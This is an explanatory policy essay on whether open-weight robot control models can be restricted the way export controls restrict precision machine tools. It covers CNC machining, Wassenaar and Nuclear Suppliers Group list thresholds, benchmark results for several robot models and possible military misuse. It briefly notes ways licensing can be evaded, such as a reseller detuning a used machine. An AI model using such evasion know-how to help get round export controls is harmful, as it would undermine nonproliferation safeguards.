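# Can the spread of open robot control models be governed like dual-use machine tools?

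## Machine tools, robot control models and export controls

A machine tool is a powered machine that cuts, grinds or otherwise shapes metal and other solid materials. Common kinds include lathes, milling machines and grinders. Since the early Cold War, governments have restricted exports of the most precise machine tools, and of the computers that steer them, because the same machine can make car parts and missile parts. Export law uses the term "dual-use items" for goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses.

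Robot control models are much newer than machine tools. They are trained neural networks that turn sensor readings and an instruction into robot movements, and many developers now publish theirs for anyone to download. These models may also turn out to be dual-use, because a robot that can assemble pumps for a dishwasher factory might also assemble parts for a weapon. Whether states could control them as they control machine tools depends on how each technology works and on what an export control needs to be effective.

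### From part program to cut metal

To make a part on a modern machine tool, a programmer, usually with the help of software, turns a computer design into a part program, which lists the positions the cutter must pass through and how fast it should travel and spin. The computerized numerical control (CNC) controller is the computer and software that move the machine's axes along that path while the spinning cutter removes metal. It splits the path into very small steps and sets each motor's target position at each moment. The motors drive the slides and turntables, sensors measure the position each axis has actually reached, and the controller corrects the difference. The basic loop has no camera and does not assess the part, so the machine will cut the wrong block of steel if someone clamps it in place.

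An axis is one direction of movement. *Critical Technology Assessment* (Watts, Bolton and Miller, 2009), a US Commerce Department study, describes the typical five-axis machine as having three straight-line axes and two rotary ones, which tilt or turn the cutter or the workpiece. The key figure is the number of contouring axes, which are those the controller can coordinate at the same time to cut a curved surface.

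A propeller or turbine blade twists along its length, so the best angle for the cutter changes from point to point. A three-axis machine holds the cutter at one angle, so it leaves small ridges and cannot reach some parts of the blade until an operator stops the machine and clamps the piece in a new position. Each new clamping can introduce errors, as Watts and colleagues note. A machine that moves five axes together can keep the cutter at the right angle to the surface and finish the piece without reclamping. This has direct military value for submarines, because a blade that departs from its designed shape makes more noise, which makes the submarine easier to detect.

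Precision turning, milling and grinding are used to make military parts such as quiet propellers, compressor blades, gyroscopes and nuclear weapon parts. The civilian uses are more numerous and varied. The main ones are aircraft, engine and car parts, but companies applying for US export licences also wanted five-axis machines to make moulds for shoe soles and equipment for the artificial insemination of cattle.

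### From camera image to movement

In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write a robot control model as $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$. The model takes what the robot observes at time $t$ and gives a distribution over what the robot should do next. The observation $o_t$ has three parts: images from one or more cameras, an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", and the robot's own state, such as its joint angles. The output $A_t$ is a short sequence of $H$ future movements, called an action chunk. In most models for arms and hands, each movement is a target position for the gripper or hand, and a separate, simpler controller in the robot drives the motors to reach it.

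The robot then carries out the chunk, the cameras take new images, and the model computes the next chunk. NVIDIA's GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots, needs about 64 milliseconds to compute a chunk of 16 movements on a single data-centre graphics processor. Larger models compute only a few chunks per second. A robot that waited for each one would move in jerks, so newer systems compute the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the current one.

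Most robot control models today are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers start with a model of images and text, which already encodes some information about what a cup or a sink is, and train it further to output actions. A smaller family, the world-action models, usually starts from a model that generates video. These learn to predict both how the scene will change and which movements to make. AI can also control robots in other ways. Kadam and Parsa point out that Google's general models Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen control robot arms by writing and running code, without outputting movements directly.

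A CNC controller follows a path that a person planned in advance for one part, while a robot control model computes its own path based on its current surroundings. Most of a machine tool's value is in its heavy, accurately built metal, whereas a robot control model's capabilities are in its weights.

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine which movements the model outputs for given images and words. OpenVLA, a VLA released in 2024, has about 7 billion of them. They take up 15 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick, and the model runs on one high-end gaming graphics card. SmolVLA, from 2025, has fewer than half a billion parameters and is meant to run on consumer hardware.

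A model has open weights when its developer has published its numerical parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Users usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on examples from their own robot or task. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies and generally does not know who holds them. A developer can instead keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests. Google's Gemini Robotics works partly this way, with a large network in the cloud and a small one on the robot. A supplier that keeps all or part of the model on its servers can cut a customer off.

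### What an export control does

An export control in its simplest form has four parts. A government publishes a list of items. Anyone who wants to send a listed item to a country the rules cover must first apply for a licence. Officials check who the buyer is and what the buyer plans to do with the item. A seller who ships without a licence, or lies to get one, faces a fine or prison.

Watts and colleagues report that the US Commerce Department denied only three of the 217 licence applications it handled between 2001 and 2007 for five-axis mills, grinders and related machines. It approved 184 and returned 30 without a decision, mostly because the applicant had not supplied information that officials asked for. The denials were based on sanctions or on a risk of diversion, meaning the movement of a controlled item to a user or use that the licence or the law forbids. The low number of denials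 is weak evidence of how well the system works, because some sellers never apply if they expect a refusal, and a buyer with something to hide may avoid the licensing office altogether.

Two kinds of rule can require an exporter to get a licence. A list control covers items that meet a written technical description, which for machine tools is based on features such as the number of contouring axes. An end-use control, also called a catch-all control, applies because of who will use an item or for what, whether or not the item is listed. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the standard cases are unlisted items bound for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. End-use controls can cover more items than lists do, but they work only if somebody knows, or has reason to suspect, where the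 item is going.

Export controls also cover more than physical goods. *The Commerce Control List*, in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines "items" as commodities, software and technology. A five-axis mill, for example, is a commodity. In 2009 the US list also had an entry for software that lets an electronic device act as a controller for more than four contouring axes, and others for the technology needed to develop or produce the machines. "Technology" here means the specific information someone needs to develop, produce or use a product, such as blueprints, formulae or manuals. The control covers only information "required" for the performance that put the product on the list. Canada's foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, states in its guide that required technology stays under control even when it also applies to an uncontrolled item.

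SIPRI considers that a trained AI model could count as software or as technology under export controls, and adds that many states have no clear position on how the rules apply. It also notes that software and technology "in the public domain" are generally exempt, which bears directly on open weights. This is known as the public-domain exclusion. Enforcement has to rely on audits and digital forensics, according to the same analysis, because a model nearly always travels as data over a network, where customs officers have nothing to inspect.

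Governments coordinate their export control lists because a buyer refused by one country could otherwise buy from another. Western states set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc, and closed it in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and maintains common lists of arms and dual-use items. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page, its 42 member states make decisions by consensus, but each decides alone whether to grant a licence. Russia is a member and can therefore veto new entries to the lists, while China is not a member.

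The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has 48 member governments, does similar work for items that could help make nuclear weapons, and has had a dual-use list since 1992. Its guidelines are not legally binding; members carry them out through national law. *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the group's account of itself circulated by the International Atomic Energy Agency, says that the dual-use list covers only items that are "significant" and "controllable". A dangerous item therefore does not belong on the list if no control on it would work.

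### The question and its four premises

Suppose open robot control models become good enough for most physical tasks. Could states then limit who obtains and uses them, using controls like those on precision machine tools, and with similar success?

The opening condition supposes, roughly, a future in which someone could download a model, put it on a robot that is on general sale, and have it do most of the manual work a trained person does. Current models can't do this, and some with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. The more tasks a model can do, the more likely it is that some of them are useful for making or using weapons, and the harder it is to tell from the model which tasks a user has in mind. A five-axis mill already presents this problem to some extent, as the shoe soles show, but a general model would present it to a much greater extent.

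The case for treating the models like machine tools rests on four premises:

1. A written technical description can pick out the item without sweeping in a great deal else.
2. A state can see a transfer of the item and stop it.
3. The item has few suppliers, and their governments cooperate.
4. The item depends on hardware that is scarce.

If all four premises hold, a licence requirement should keep the item from most of the users a state wants to exclude, without overburdening everyone else. The first two resemble assumptions identified in earlier research on export controls. *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* (Evans 2009), an Oxford doctoral thesis, argues that international cooperation on these controls assumes it is possible to know whom to target, control the transfer of technology and define the items. With open weights, the assumption about knowing the target largely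 becomes part of the second premise, because a developer who posts a file for everyone has no buyer to check.

The premises are not equally important. If many suppliers outside the control sell an equivalent item, even perfect border enforcement achieves little. Scarce hardware, however, could make up for weak border enforcement. If the weights spread everywhere but capable robots stayed rare and hard to build, a state could leave the weights uncontrolled and license the robots. Unlike a model file, a machine tool meets the fourth premise almost automatically, because it is itself a large piece of precision hardware that has to travel by truck or ship.

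Machine tools do not fully satisfy the premises either. By 2009, Watts and colleagues had concluded that China and Taiwan could make five-axis mills with positioning accuracy comparable to that of American ones, which weakens the third premise. The argument could therefore fail because a premise is false of robot control models, or because it was already doubtful for machine tools, in which case controls on machine tools were less successful than people assume. Controls can also succeed in part, since one that only makes a forbidden machine slower and more expensive to obtain may still be worth having.

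The sections below test each side's premises against the enforcement record for machine tools and what developers have built and published. They start with what open robot control models can do and their marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. If that harm is small, a control can prevent little.

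## What open robot control models can do and what harm they could add

The harm an open robot control model could add depends on what it can do and what the person who downloads it still has to supply. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tests on six published models. They are a fair sample of what anyone can download, though not a full list.

### Six published models

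Four of the six are VLAs: π0.5 from the American start-up Physical Intelligence, GR00T N1.7 from the chip maker NVIDIA, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, and UnifoLM-VLA-0 from the Chinese robot maker Unitree. The other two, FastWAM and Cosmos Policy, are world-action models.

All six models compute an action chunk by starting with random numbers and correcting them in four to ten passes until they describe a usable movement. Their designs otherwise differ. π0.5 is a single network that first writes a short subtask in words and then computes the movements for it. GR00T N1.7 joins two networks, one that interprets the images and the instruction and another that turns the result into movements. NVIDIA trained this model on about 32,000 hours of real data and 8,000 hours of simulated data. The training data include 20,000 hours of first-person video of people, according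 to Kadam and Parsa, so not all of it had to come from robots.

FastWAM learns to predict future video during training but skips that step when it controls a robot (Yang, Rong and colleagues, 2026, *HWAM*). Cosmos Policy keeps the design of a video generator. It produces the robot's movements in the same internal frames as the predicted images, along with an estimate of how good the outcome is likely to be, so it can compare plans before it acts.

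Wang and colleagues measured what each model needs to run:

| Model | Type | Parameters (billions) | Graphics memory (GiB, roughly gigabytes) | Time per computation (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | VLA | 3.6 | 14.2 | 59 |
| GR00T N1.7 | VLA | 3.4 | 7.6 | 19 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | VLA | 4.7 | 10.1 | 25 |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | VLA | 8.9 | 17.9 | 20 |
| FastWAM | World-action | 12.4 | 26.3 | 45 |
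| Cosmos Policy | World-action | 2.0 | 8.5 | 21 |

The times depend partly on the hardware and software used in each run, so they can't be used to rank the models. The memory figures matter more here because they show that a gaming graphics card with 24 GB of memory can hold any of these models except FastWAM. These models are small compared with leading language models, which will matter for legal limits based on training compute.

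Kadam and Parsa found that in most research papers, the model still runs on a desktop or data-centre graphics card near the robot, but that is changing. NVIDIA supports GR00T N1.7 on its Jetson computers, which are small enough to mount on the robot. Jetson AI Lab's *OpenPi π₀.₅ on Jetson Thor* is a step-by-step tutorial for running π0.5 on one of them.

Some of the most capable models are not public. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), which announced a successor to π0.5 in April, reports that the new model can carry out tasks that were never in its training data. A robot running the model folded laundry even though the company had no laundry data for that robot. π0.7 is not much bigger than the published models. It combines a 4-billion-parameter language model with an 860-million-parameter action component, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like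 generalization, flaws included*.

The weights of π0.7 do not appear to be public. An unofficial Chinese-language guide, *π₀.₇ (Pi-0.7) 训练范式与数据*, stated in spring 2026 that Physical Intelligence's public code stopped at π0.5. That could change, since the company described π0.5 in April 2025 and released it that September. Other developers release weights without such a delay, as the robotics company Robbyant did when it published those of LingBot-VLA 2.0 along with the paper describing it.

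### Adapting a model to a new robot

A downloaded model often fails on a robot it was not trained for, because training links images from particular cameras to the movements of particular arms. When Physical Intelligence released π0, the predecessor of π0.5, it warned users that the model "may or may not work for you".

The usual remedy is fine-tuning on demonstrations. An operator repeatedly steers the robot through the task by remote control, and the model trains on the recordings. Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at the robot maker LimX Dynamics, fine-tuned several models for a full-size humanoid with between 404 and 4,220 recordings per task. At one minute per recording, an operator would need about 7 to 70 hours for each task.

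Computing costs little by comparison. In *Retrieve, Don't Retrain*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) put the computing for Cosmos Policy at roughly 24 hours per task on one graphics processor, or 72 dollars at three dollars an hour. For π0.5, Physical Intelligence lists 22.5 GB of graphics memory for light fine-tuning and 70 GB for full fine-tuning. A good gaming card has enough memory for the first, but the second requires a data-centre card.

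Demonstrations are also getting faster to collect. Park and colleagues note that people can record their own hands doing a task about 18 times faster than they can steer a robot through it. Their system looks up the most similar recorded movement at every step and corrects it for the robot's body, so a new task needs new recordings but no new training. On five simulated tasks outside its training, it succeeded 31.5% of the time, compared with 4.0% for the ordinary version of Cosmos Policy. Simply replaying the nearest recording succeeded 26.0% of the time, so most of the gain came from having the recordings.

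Kadam and Parsa report that DreamZero, a world-action model with 14 billion parameters, adapted to a new robot from 30 minutes of recorded play. Wang and colleagues left DreamZero out of their comparison because they found no version that the public could run in July 2026.

Someone who downloads an open model today needs much less expertise in robot programming, but still needs a robot, a graphics card and, for most tasks, a person to spend days demonstrating what to do.

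### Results in simulation

Wang and colleagues first tested the models on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. Each model attempted every task 50 times in each of three runs with different random starting conditions, for a total of 6,000 attempts per model. The researchers then used LIBERO-Plus, which has about 10,000 versions of the same tasks with alterations such as a different camera position, a changed robot, new lighting or a rearranged table. A third set, LIBERO-Para, rewords the instruction without changing its meaning.

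These are the success rates, in per cent:

| Model | Unaltered tasks | Camera moved | Robot changed | Objects rearranged | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.5 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 86.5 | 71.3 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 38.4 | 74.9 | 74.3 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.1 | 40.2 | 55.6 | 75.9 | 75.7 |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.9 | 57.0 | 68.4 | 79.2 | 82.2 |
| FastWAM | 96.6 | 44.7 | 72.0 | 79.5 | 51.2 |
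| Cosmos Policy | 97.6 | 72.7 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 70.5 |

The models' scores on the unaltered tasks differ by less than two points. Moving the camera lowers the average to 58% and changing the robot lowers it to 60%, but new lighting lowers it only to 95%. (Wang and colleagues describe the robot change as one of appearance or body, while Kadam and Parsa describe it as a different starting pose.) Xiaomi's model scores highest on the unaltered tasks and lowest with a moved camera, so a high score on the standard test is a poor guide to how a model will do under other conditions.

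Kadam and Parsa describe a harsher test, LIBERO-PRO, in which the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell from above 90% to zero when objects were placed slightly away from their training positions. The models seem to have memorised positions more than they learned the skill.

These drops matter for misuse because anyone who downloads a model will mount their own camera on their own robot. Fine-tuning would recover part of the loss, but Wang and colleagues did none for the altered tasks. They ran everything in simulation, and they consider only three of their six sets of results (π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and FastWAM) close enough to the official procedure for strict comparison. The gap between standard and altered tasks is just as clear in those three.

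### A general model that moved robot arms

Robot-specific training may prove unnecessary. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, tested whether GPT-6 Astra, a general model from OpenAI, could move robot arms without a robot control model. They gave it camera images, readings of the robot's own position and five software tools. One tool moved the gripper by a distance and angle the model chose, up to 20 centimetres and 90 degrees at a time. After each move, the model received new images and chose the next move.

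The researchers ran more than 2,000 trials. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 76.0% of attempts on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, and in 26.9% on RoboDojo, a much harder set of tasks that includes fastening screws and plugging in a charger. Both results were the best in the comparison, ahead of models trained on robot data. On both benchmarks, however, the prompt included a demonstration consisting of video frames, written steps and recorded movements.

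The model did badly with complicated hands, scoring 19.0% on a simulated humanoid with jointed fingers, while the best specialised model scored 60.5%. It also struggled to turn and align objects. Without demonstrations, it solved four of 36 scenes designed around that problem, such as carrying a long bar through a narrow opening.

The next test used a real two-armed robot on wheels, with five tasks and five attempts at each. Without a demonstration, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 10 of 25 attempts. It put a block in a bowl every time but never grasped a mango that was longer than the gripper's widest opening. With one demonstration of a similar task in the prompt, it succeeded in 20 of 25 attempts, including three of the five with the mango. During one attempt to rearrange a shelf, the robot knocked the shelf over.

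It was also slow, averaging 28 minutes per attempt on RoboDojo, more than ten times as long as a family of specialised models needed. Some attempts on the real robot took about 20 minutes.

The increase from 10 to 20 successes is important, although five attempts per task is a small sample. A single example in the prompt was enough to achieve what otherwise takes hundreds of recordings. OpenAI can cut off a customer who misuses GPT-6 Astra, but nobody could cut off users of an open-weight general model of similar ability. An export rule written only for robot control models might not cover such a model.

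### Results on real robots

The published models do much worse on real robots than on LIBERO. In *From Foundation to Application*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained each of several models on nine two-handed tasks at once, including packing eggs, replacing a paper roll and taking a bowl out of a microwave, and then tested each model on two kinds of robot. GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 17.8% of attempts on one robot and 5.6% on the other. π0.5 succeeded in 32.2% and 8.9%, and the researchers' own LingBot-VLA 2.0 in 34.4% and 15.6%.

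Many failures came late in the task. When packing a toolbox on the better robot, LingBot-VLA 2.0 earned 60% of the points for intermediate steps but never finished the job.

Unfamiliar conditions also lowered success rates when the same researchers had a wheeled robot collect fruit and a drink and put them in a refrigerator. LingBot-VLA 2.0 succeeded in 60% of attempts under familiar conditions, but in only 13% when they moved the robot's starting point by up to 10 centimetres and swapped in new kinds of fruit and a new drink. π0.5's success rate fell from 47% to 7%.

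Yang and colleagues got somewhat higher success rates on their humanoid, using a separate set of recordings for each task. π0.5 put the right sweet in the right part of a tray in 62.5% of attempts. It moved four objects into a basket in 45.0% of attempts, after training on 4,220 recordings of that task. FastWAM never completed the basket task because it failed to grasp the basket.

Both teams were promoting a rival model, so they had a motive to tune their own more carefully than the others. That is more reason to distrust the rankings than the overall success rates, because their own models also failed often. LimX's HWAM completed the basket task in 46.7% of attempts.

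### A test for "most physical tasks"

None of these benchmarks can show when open models have become good enough for most physical tasks. A usable test would need to cover the range of tasks, reliability, speed and unfamiliar settings. One way to combine them is to take a sample of manual jobs from labour statistics and weight each by the share of working hours it represents:

$$S=\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}\left[\,p_i\ge 0.95\ \text{and}\ t_i\le 2h_i\,\right]$$

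Here $w_i$ is the share of all manual working hours that go to job $i$, and $p_i$ is the fraction of attempts that the robot completes without help. The robot takes an average time of $t_i$ per completed job, including time spent on failed attempts, and a trained worker takes $h_i$. The bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The model passes if $S$ is above one half.

Every attempt should use a workplace, objects and a robot that were absent from the model's training. The testers could allow a fixed amount of adaptation beforehand, say one working day of demonstrations. Without a limit, the results would depend on how long people were willing to keep demonstrating.

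The thresholds are judgement calls, but there are reasons for them. The reliability threshold has to apply to the whole job because the chance of failure grows with each step. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a ten-step job only about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$). The speed threshold is looser because a robot can work through the night.

The test would also need far more attempts than researchers usually make. A model would have to succeed about 59 times in a row for testers to be 95% confident that its true success rate on that job was at least 95%. Zhou and colleagues made five attempts per task on their real robot, and Wu and colleagues made 15 per condition in their refrigerator task.

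No model described here would come close to passing. π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 fall far short on reliability even after training on the task, and GPT-6 Astra fails on speed as well. But weights that are harmless when published may become more useful later without further action by the developer. Kadam and Parsa report that a better fine-tuning method alone raised OpenVLA's average success rate on LIBERO from 76.5% to 97.1%.

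A model could also do damage long before it passed. An attack drone that misses one time in three is still a usable weapon, even though a packing plant couldn't use a robot that drops one egg in three. How reliable a model must be depends on the harm, so this section considers three kinds separately: robots that make weapons, robots used as weapons, and robots that replace scarce workers in a war economy.

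### Robots that make weapons

This harm is closest to the one that machine-tool controls address. But the machine tool does the cutting to a fine tolerance, and a robot run by such a model can only do the work around it, such as loading blanks, swapping cutters, and cleaning and assembling parts.

Arms factories can already do this work by hiring people or, for long runs of identical parts, by using ordinary industrial robots that repeat a fixed program. A robot control model would add most where neither option works well, for example in a small workshop that changes its product often or can't find skilled staff. It might also appeal to people running a hidden weapons workshop, because they would need fewer workers, any of whom might reveal the secret.

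For now, the models are weak at precise manipulation. In Zhou and colleagues' simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only 36% of attempts at tasks that need tight alignment or insertion, compared with 73% at tasks that depend on understanding an instruction.

The robots also add errors. Yang and colleagues compared the joint angles that a model commands with the angles the robot actually reaches when the command is roughly constant. The average error was 2.9 degrees on the humanoid and 0.4 degrees on a pair of fixed arms. If the arm were 60 centimetres long, these errors in the shoulder alone would shift the hand by about 3 centimetres on the humanoid and 4 millimetres on the fixed arms. The model can use camera images to correct some of the error, but precision machine tools are accurate to a few thousandths of a millimetre.

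There is no well-documented case of anyone using a robot control model to make weapons. The added risk today is probably close to zero from states with an arms industry and small from anyone else. It would rise if models became good at assembly, especially from groups that have parts and machines but few skilled workers.

### Robots used as weapons

Most of the recorded uses of open robotics technology by militaries and armed groups involve ordinary software, not trained models. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) collects the main cases. Researchers built ROS, the Robot Operating System, as free software for civilian robots, and a version called ROS-M now supports military robots. Betaflight is free flight-control software for small drones with several rotors, and Ukrainian manufacturers use it widely in drones that fly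 into their targets and explode. For almost a decade, armed groups such as the Islamic State have used open software and shop-bought drones for attacks in the Middle East.

The nearest case with open weights is Meta's Llama, a family of language models, which both the American and the Chinese military reportedly use.

Righetti and Boulanin caution that military use is not the same as misuse, and Ukraine's defence is an obvious example of the difference. The cases do show that the original developers had no say in the military use.

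The same evidence can support opposite conclusions about open robot control models. One reading is that they add little risk, because the dangerous capability is already available. Righetti and Boulanin themselves point out that any motivated person or group can build a mobile weapon from open designs and shop-bought parts. A drone that only has to follow a vehicle doesn't need a general-purpose model, and a smaller program written for that task will run faster on a cheaper chip.

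Righetti and Boulanin, by contrast, argue that general models are becoming "misuse-ready", because one model works across many robots and sensors and so takes less engineering to adapt to a new purpose. The danger, on this view, is that a group that could never have written its own navigation software might fine-tune someone else's.

The right reading depends on the robot. The first is more convincing for flying drones at present, because cheap and effective means already exist. The six models Wang and colleagues tested control robot arms and hands and would not help a drone fly.

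Navigation models are a closer fit. Kadam and Parsa describe NavFoM, a single model trained for four-legged robots, drones, wheeled robots and cars. A model like this could add more harm on the ground than in the air, because ground robots have to find their way through buildings they have never seen, and armed groups have no ground equivalent of the cheap quadcopter.

Researchers usually run open robot control models on a separate computer and send commands to the robot by radio, which an enemy can jam. This limits the harm the models could do, but moving them to onboard computers such as the Jetson would remove that limit.

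### Robots that replace workers in a war economy

A country at war has to draw its soldiers and factory workers from the same population. Robots that could pack food, move freight or assemble trucks would ease the resulting labor shortage, even if they never handled weapons. Governments have other ways to cope, such as longer hours, higher wages, foreign workers and conventional automation, but each has limits. Conventional automation, in particular, takes months of engineering for each task.

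Generality matters most for this harm, because a weapon needs one skill, while relieving a labour shortage means doing a large share of all jobs at an acceptable speed and cost. An open model would therefore add very little to this harm until it came close to passing the test above. After that, it could add more than in either of the other two cases, because the country would not have to pay to develop such a model itself.

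Even then, a country would gain little from downloading the weights unless it could also build or import enough robots. A robot that only just met the speed limit and worked 20 hours a day would do the work of 1.25 people on eight-hour shifts, so replacing 100,000 workers would take 80,000 robots.

It would also be very hard to tell this use from a harmless one. A robot that stacks shelves in a supermarket frees a person to work in an artillery shell factory, but nothing about the robot, the shop or the model would look military. Even if the buyer truthfully told a licensing officer how the model would be used, the officer might not be able to tell whether it would help arms production.

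The effect of withholding a model also depends on who else publishes one. China has its own developers and would lose little if American companies stopped releasing weights. Russia or Iran might benefit more from open models, but either could download Xiaomi's or Unitree's models instead of NVIDIA's. The Chinese models are not clearly worse on the tests so far.

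## What machine-tool controls cover and how a licence works

Export lists describe machine tools by features that a technician can count or measure. The first premise, that a workable written description is possible, therefore holds better for machine tools than for most technologies, although applying the descriptions takes some effort.

Entries 2B001 and 2B201 cover most machine tools. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all use these numbers. The 2 stands for materials processing and the B for production and test equipment; software entries have a D instead of the B. The last three digits show which group of states agreed the entry. The UK's *Dual-Use List* (2025) marks entries numbered from 001 with a W for Wassenaar, and those in the 200s with an N for the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

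Entry 2B001 therefore mainly concerns conventional arms, and 2B201 nuclear weapons. *安全保障貿易管理の最近の動向* (2025), a briefing by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), gives making centrifuges to enrich uranium as an example of a military use of machine tools, and making cars as a civilian one.

The table gives the main limits in micrometres (µm), or thousandths of a millimetre. The limits for 2B001 come from *Category 2* (2020), the EU list as it stood in British law in October 2020. The limits for 2B201 come from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), which that entry puts into national law.

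| Machine | 2B001: repeatability at or below | Nuclear entry: positioning accuracy below |
|---|---|---|
| Lathe, two or more contouring axes | 0.9 µm (travel under 1 m) or 1.1 µm (longer) | 6 µm |
| Mill, three straight axes and one rotary | 0.9 µm (travel under 1 m) or 1.1 µm (longer) | 6 µm |
| Mill, five or more contouring axes | 0.9 µm (under 1 m), 1.4 µm (1 to 4 m) or 6.0 µm (4 m or more) | No limit: five axes are enough |
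| Grinder, three or four contouring axes | 1.1 µm | 4 µm |
| Grinder, five or more contouring axes | 1.1 µm (under 1 m), 1.4 µm (1 to 4 m) or 6.0 µm (4 m or more) | No limit: five axes are enough |

Both entries exempt machines that can make only certain products, such as gears, crankshafts or cutting tools. 2B001 also exempts machines that make only dental prostheses or engraved jewellery. The nuclear entry also exempts large, coarse mills whose main axis has more than 2 metres of travel and an accuracy worse than 30 µm.

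### Counting axes and measuring precision

An axis counts if it moves the tool relative to the workpiece, in step with the other axes, while the machine is cutting. A tilting spindle counts as a rotary axis, and a rotary axis need not turn through a full circle. A second slide parallel to one already counted doesn't add to the total. A machine can fall under 2B001 if the maker's specification allows for numerical control, so a buyer can't avoid the entry by ordering the machine without its controller.

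Repeatability is the amount of scatter when an axis goes to the same place again and again. To measure it, a technician sets up an instrument, usually a laser interferometer, and sends the axis to a series of target positions, five times each from the same direction. If $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the stopping points at target $i$, the repeatability of the axis is

$$R=\max_i\,4s_i$$

The technician repeats the test from the opposite direction, and the smaller of the two results counts. A limit of 0.9 µm means a standard deviation of about 0.2 µm at the worst target. For an axis longer than 2 metres, the technician tests 2-metre segments and reports the best result.

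Repeatability leaves out any error that is the same every time. Suppose a slide is exactly on target at one end of its travel but always stops 10 µm too far at the other. If the standard deviation is 0.2 µm throughout, its repeatability is an excellent 0.8 µm. The nuclear entry uses an older measure, positioning accuracy, which does include steady errors:

$$A=\max_i(\bar{x}_i+3s_i)-\min_i(\bar{x}_i-3s_i)$$

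Here $\bar{x}_i$ is the average distance by which the axis misses target $i$. The same slide has an accuracy of 11.2 µm, well outside the 6 µm limit. However, a controller can correct most of this kind of error with a stored table of offsets, and the nuclear entry applies to the machine with all its corrections switched on. An owner can add such a table after delivery but can't easily remove scatter, which is probably why the Wassenaar states moved from accuracy to repeatability.

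Accuracy tests have strict conditions because a metre of steel grows by more than 10 µm when it warms by one degree. The Nuclear Suppliers Group requires the machine and the measuring instrument to be kept at the same temperature for 12 hours beforehand, with the slides moving as they will in the test. The instrument has to be at least four times as accurate as the machine.

Under both entries, a maker can measure five machines of one model and declare the average for each axis instead of testing every machine it sells. If a model falls only just outside the limits, the maker should confirm the figure every 18 months. Otherwise, a model that improved a little each year could become good enough to need a licence without anyone noticing.

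Used machines are harder to control because a reseller can make a good machine test badly by leaving it out of adjustment. Japan tightened its procedure in 2025. According to METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正* (2025), if a reseller relies on its own measurements to show that a machine less than 20 years old needs no licence, it must now have the original maker check those measurements and then notify the ministry. Customs officers look for the receipt for that notification.

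### Classifying two machines

One example is a machining centre for turbine blades that has three linear axes, each with less than a metre of travel, and a table that tilts and turns. The maker declares repeatabilities of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 µm for the linear axes.

The machine mills metal under numerical control and can make many kinds of part, so the exemptions for special-purpose machines do not apply. The controller can move all five axes together during a cut. At this length of travel the limit is 0.9 µm, and only one straight axis has to meet it. The 0.8 µm axis does, so the machine needs a licence under 2B001.

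Neither 2B001 nor the nuclear entry covers a three-axis mill from an ordinary job shop, with a repeatability of 3 µm and a positioning accuracy of 9 µm. The mill has no rotary axis, so it falls outside both milling rows of 2B001 in the table, and it is not a jig borer or fly cutter, the specialised precision machines that 2B001 also covers. The nuclear entry covers mills with an accuracy better than 6 µm, two contouring rotary axes, or five contouring axes in all, and this mill meets none of those criteria. The exporter would still need a licence under the end-use controls if it knew that the buyer made missiles.

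If the first machine's best axis had a repeatability of 2.5 µm, 2B001 would no longer cover it. It would still need a licence under 2B201, because five contouring axes are enough for that entry, whatever the precision.

### How the limits loosened

The gap between the two entries is fairly recent. When Watts and colleagues studied the American controls in 2009, almost any mill with five contouring axes fell under 2B001 as well. China and Taiwan already made comparable mills, so a buyer who was refused a licence could often buy one elsewhere. By October 2020, 2B001 had separate repeatability limits for five-axis mills and no longer covered ordinary ones.

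The Nuclear Suppliers Group has also revised its text as technology changed. The IAEA's *INFCIRC/254/Rev.7/Part 2* (2006) records an amendment to the entries for mills and grinders for this reason, and an earlier IAEA circular gives much the same reason for a previous revision. But the group kept the rule that five axes are enough to require a licence, so many of the machines that left the Wassenaar entry still need one for nuclear reasons. The loosening therefore freed fewer machines than the 2B001 limits alone would imply.

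A government that wants to cut off a particular destination can control much less accurate machines. A British sanctions schedule, *Other arms- and WMD-related goods and technology*, covers machines outside both entries if their positioning accuracy is 30 µm or better, which would include the job-shop mill. This limit would be unworkable for trade with most of the world, because officials would have to license a large share of all machine tools.

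### The controller entry, 2D002

Entry 2D002 is the closest existing precedent for regulating a robot's control software. It covers software that enables an electronic device or system to function as a "numerical control" unit that can coordinate more than four axes at once for contouring. The entry applies to the software "even when residing in an electronic device or system", so a company can't avoid it by loading the program onto a computer and describing the shipment as a computer.

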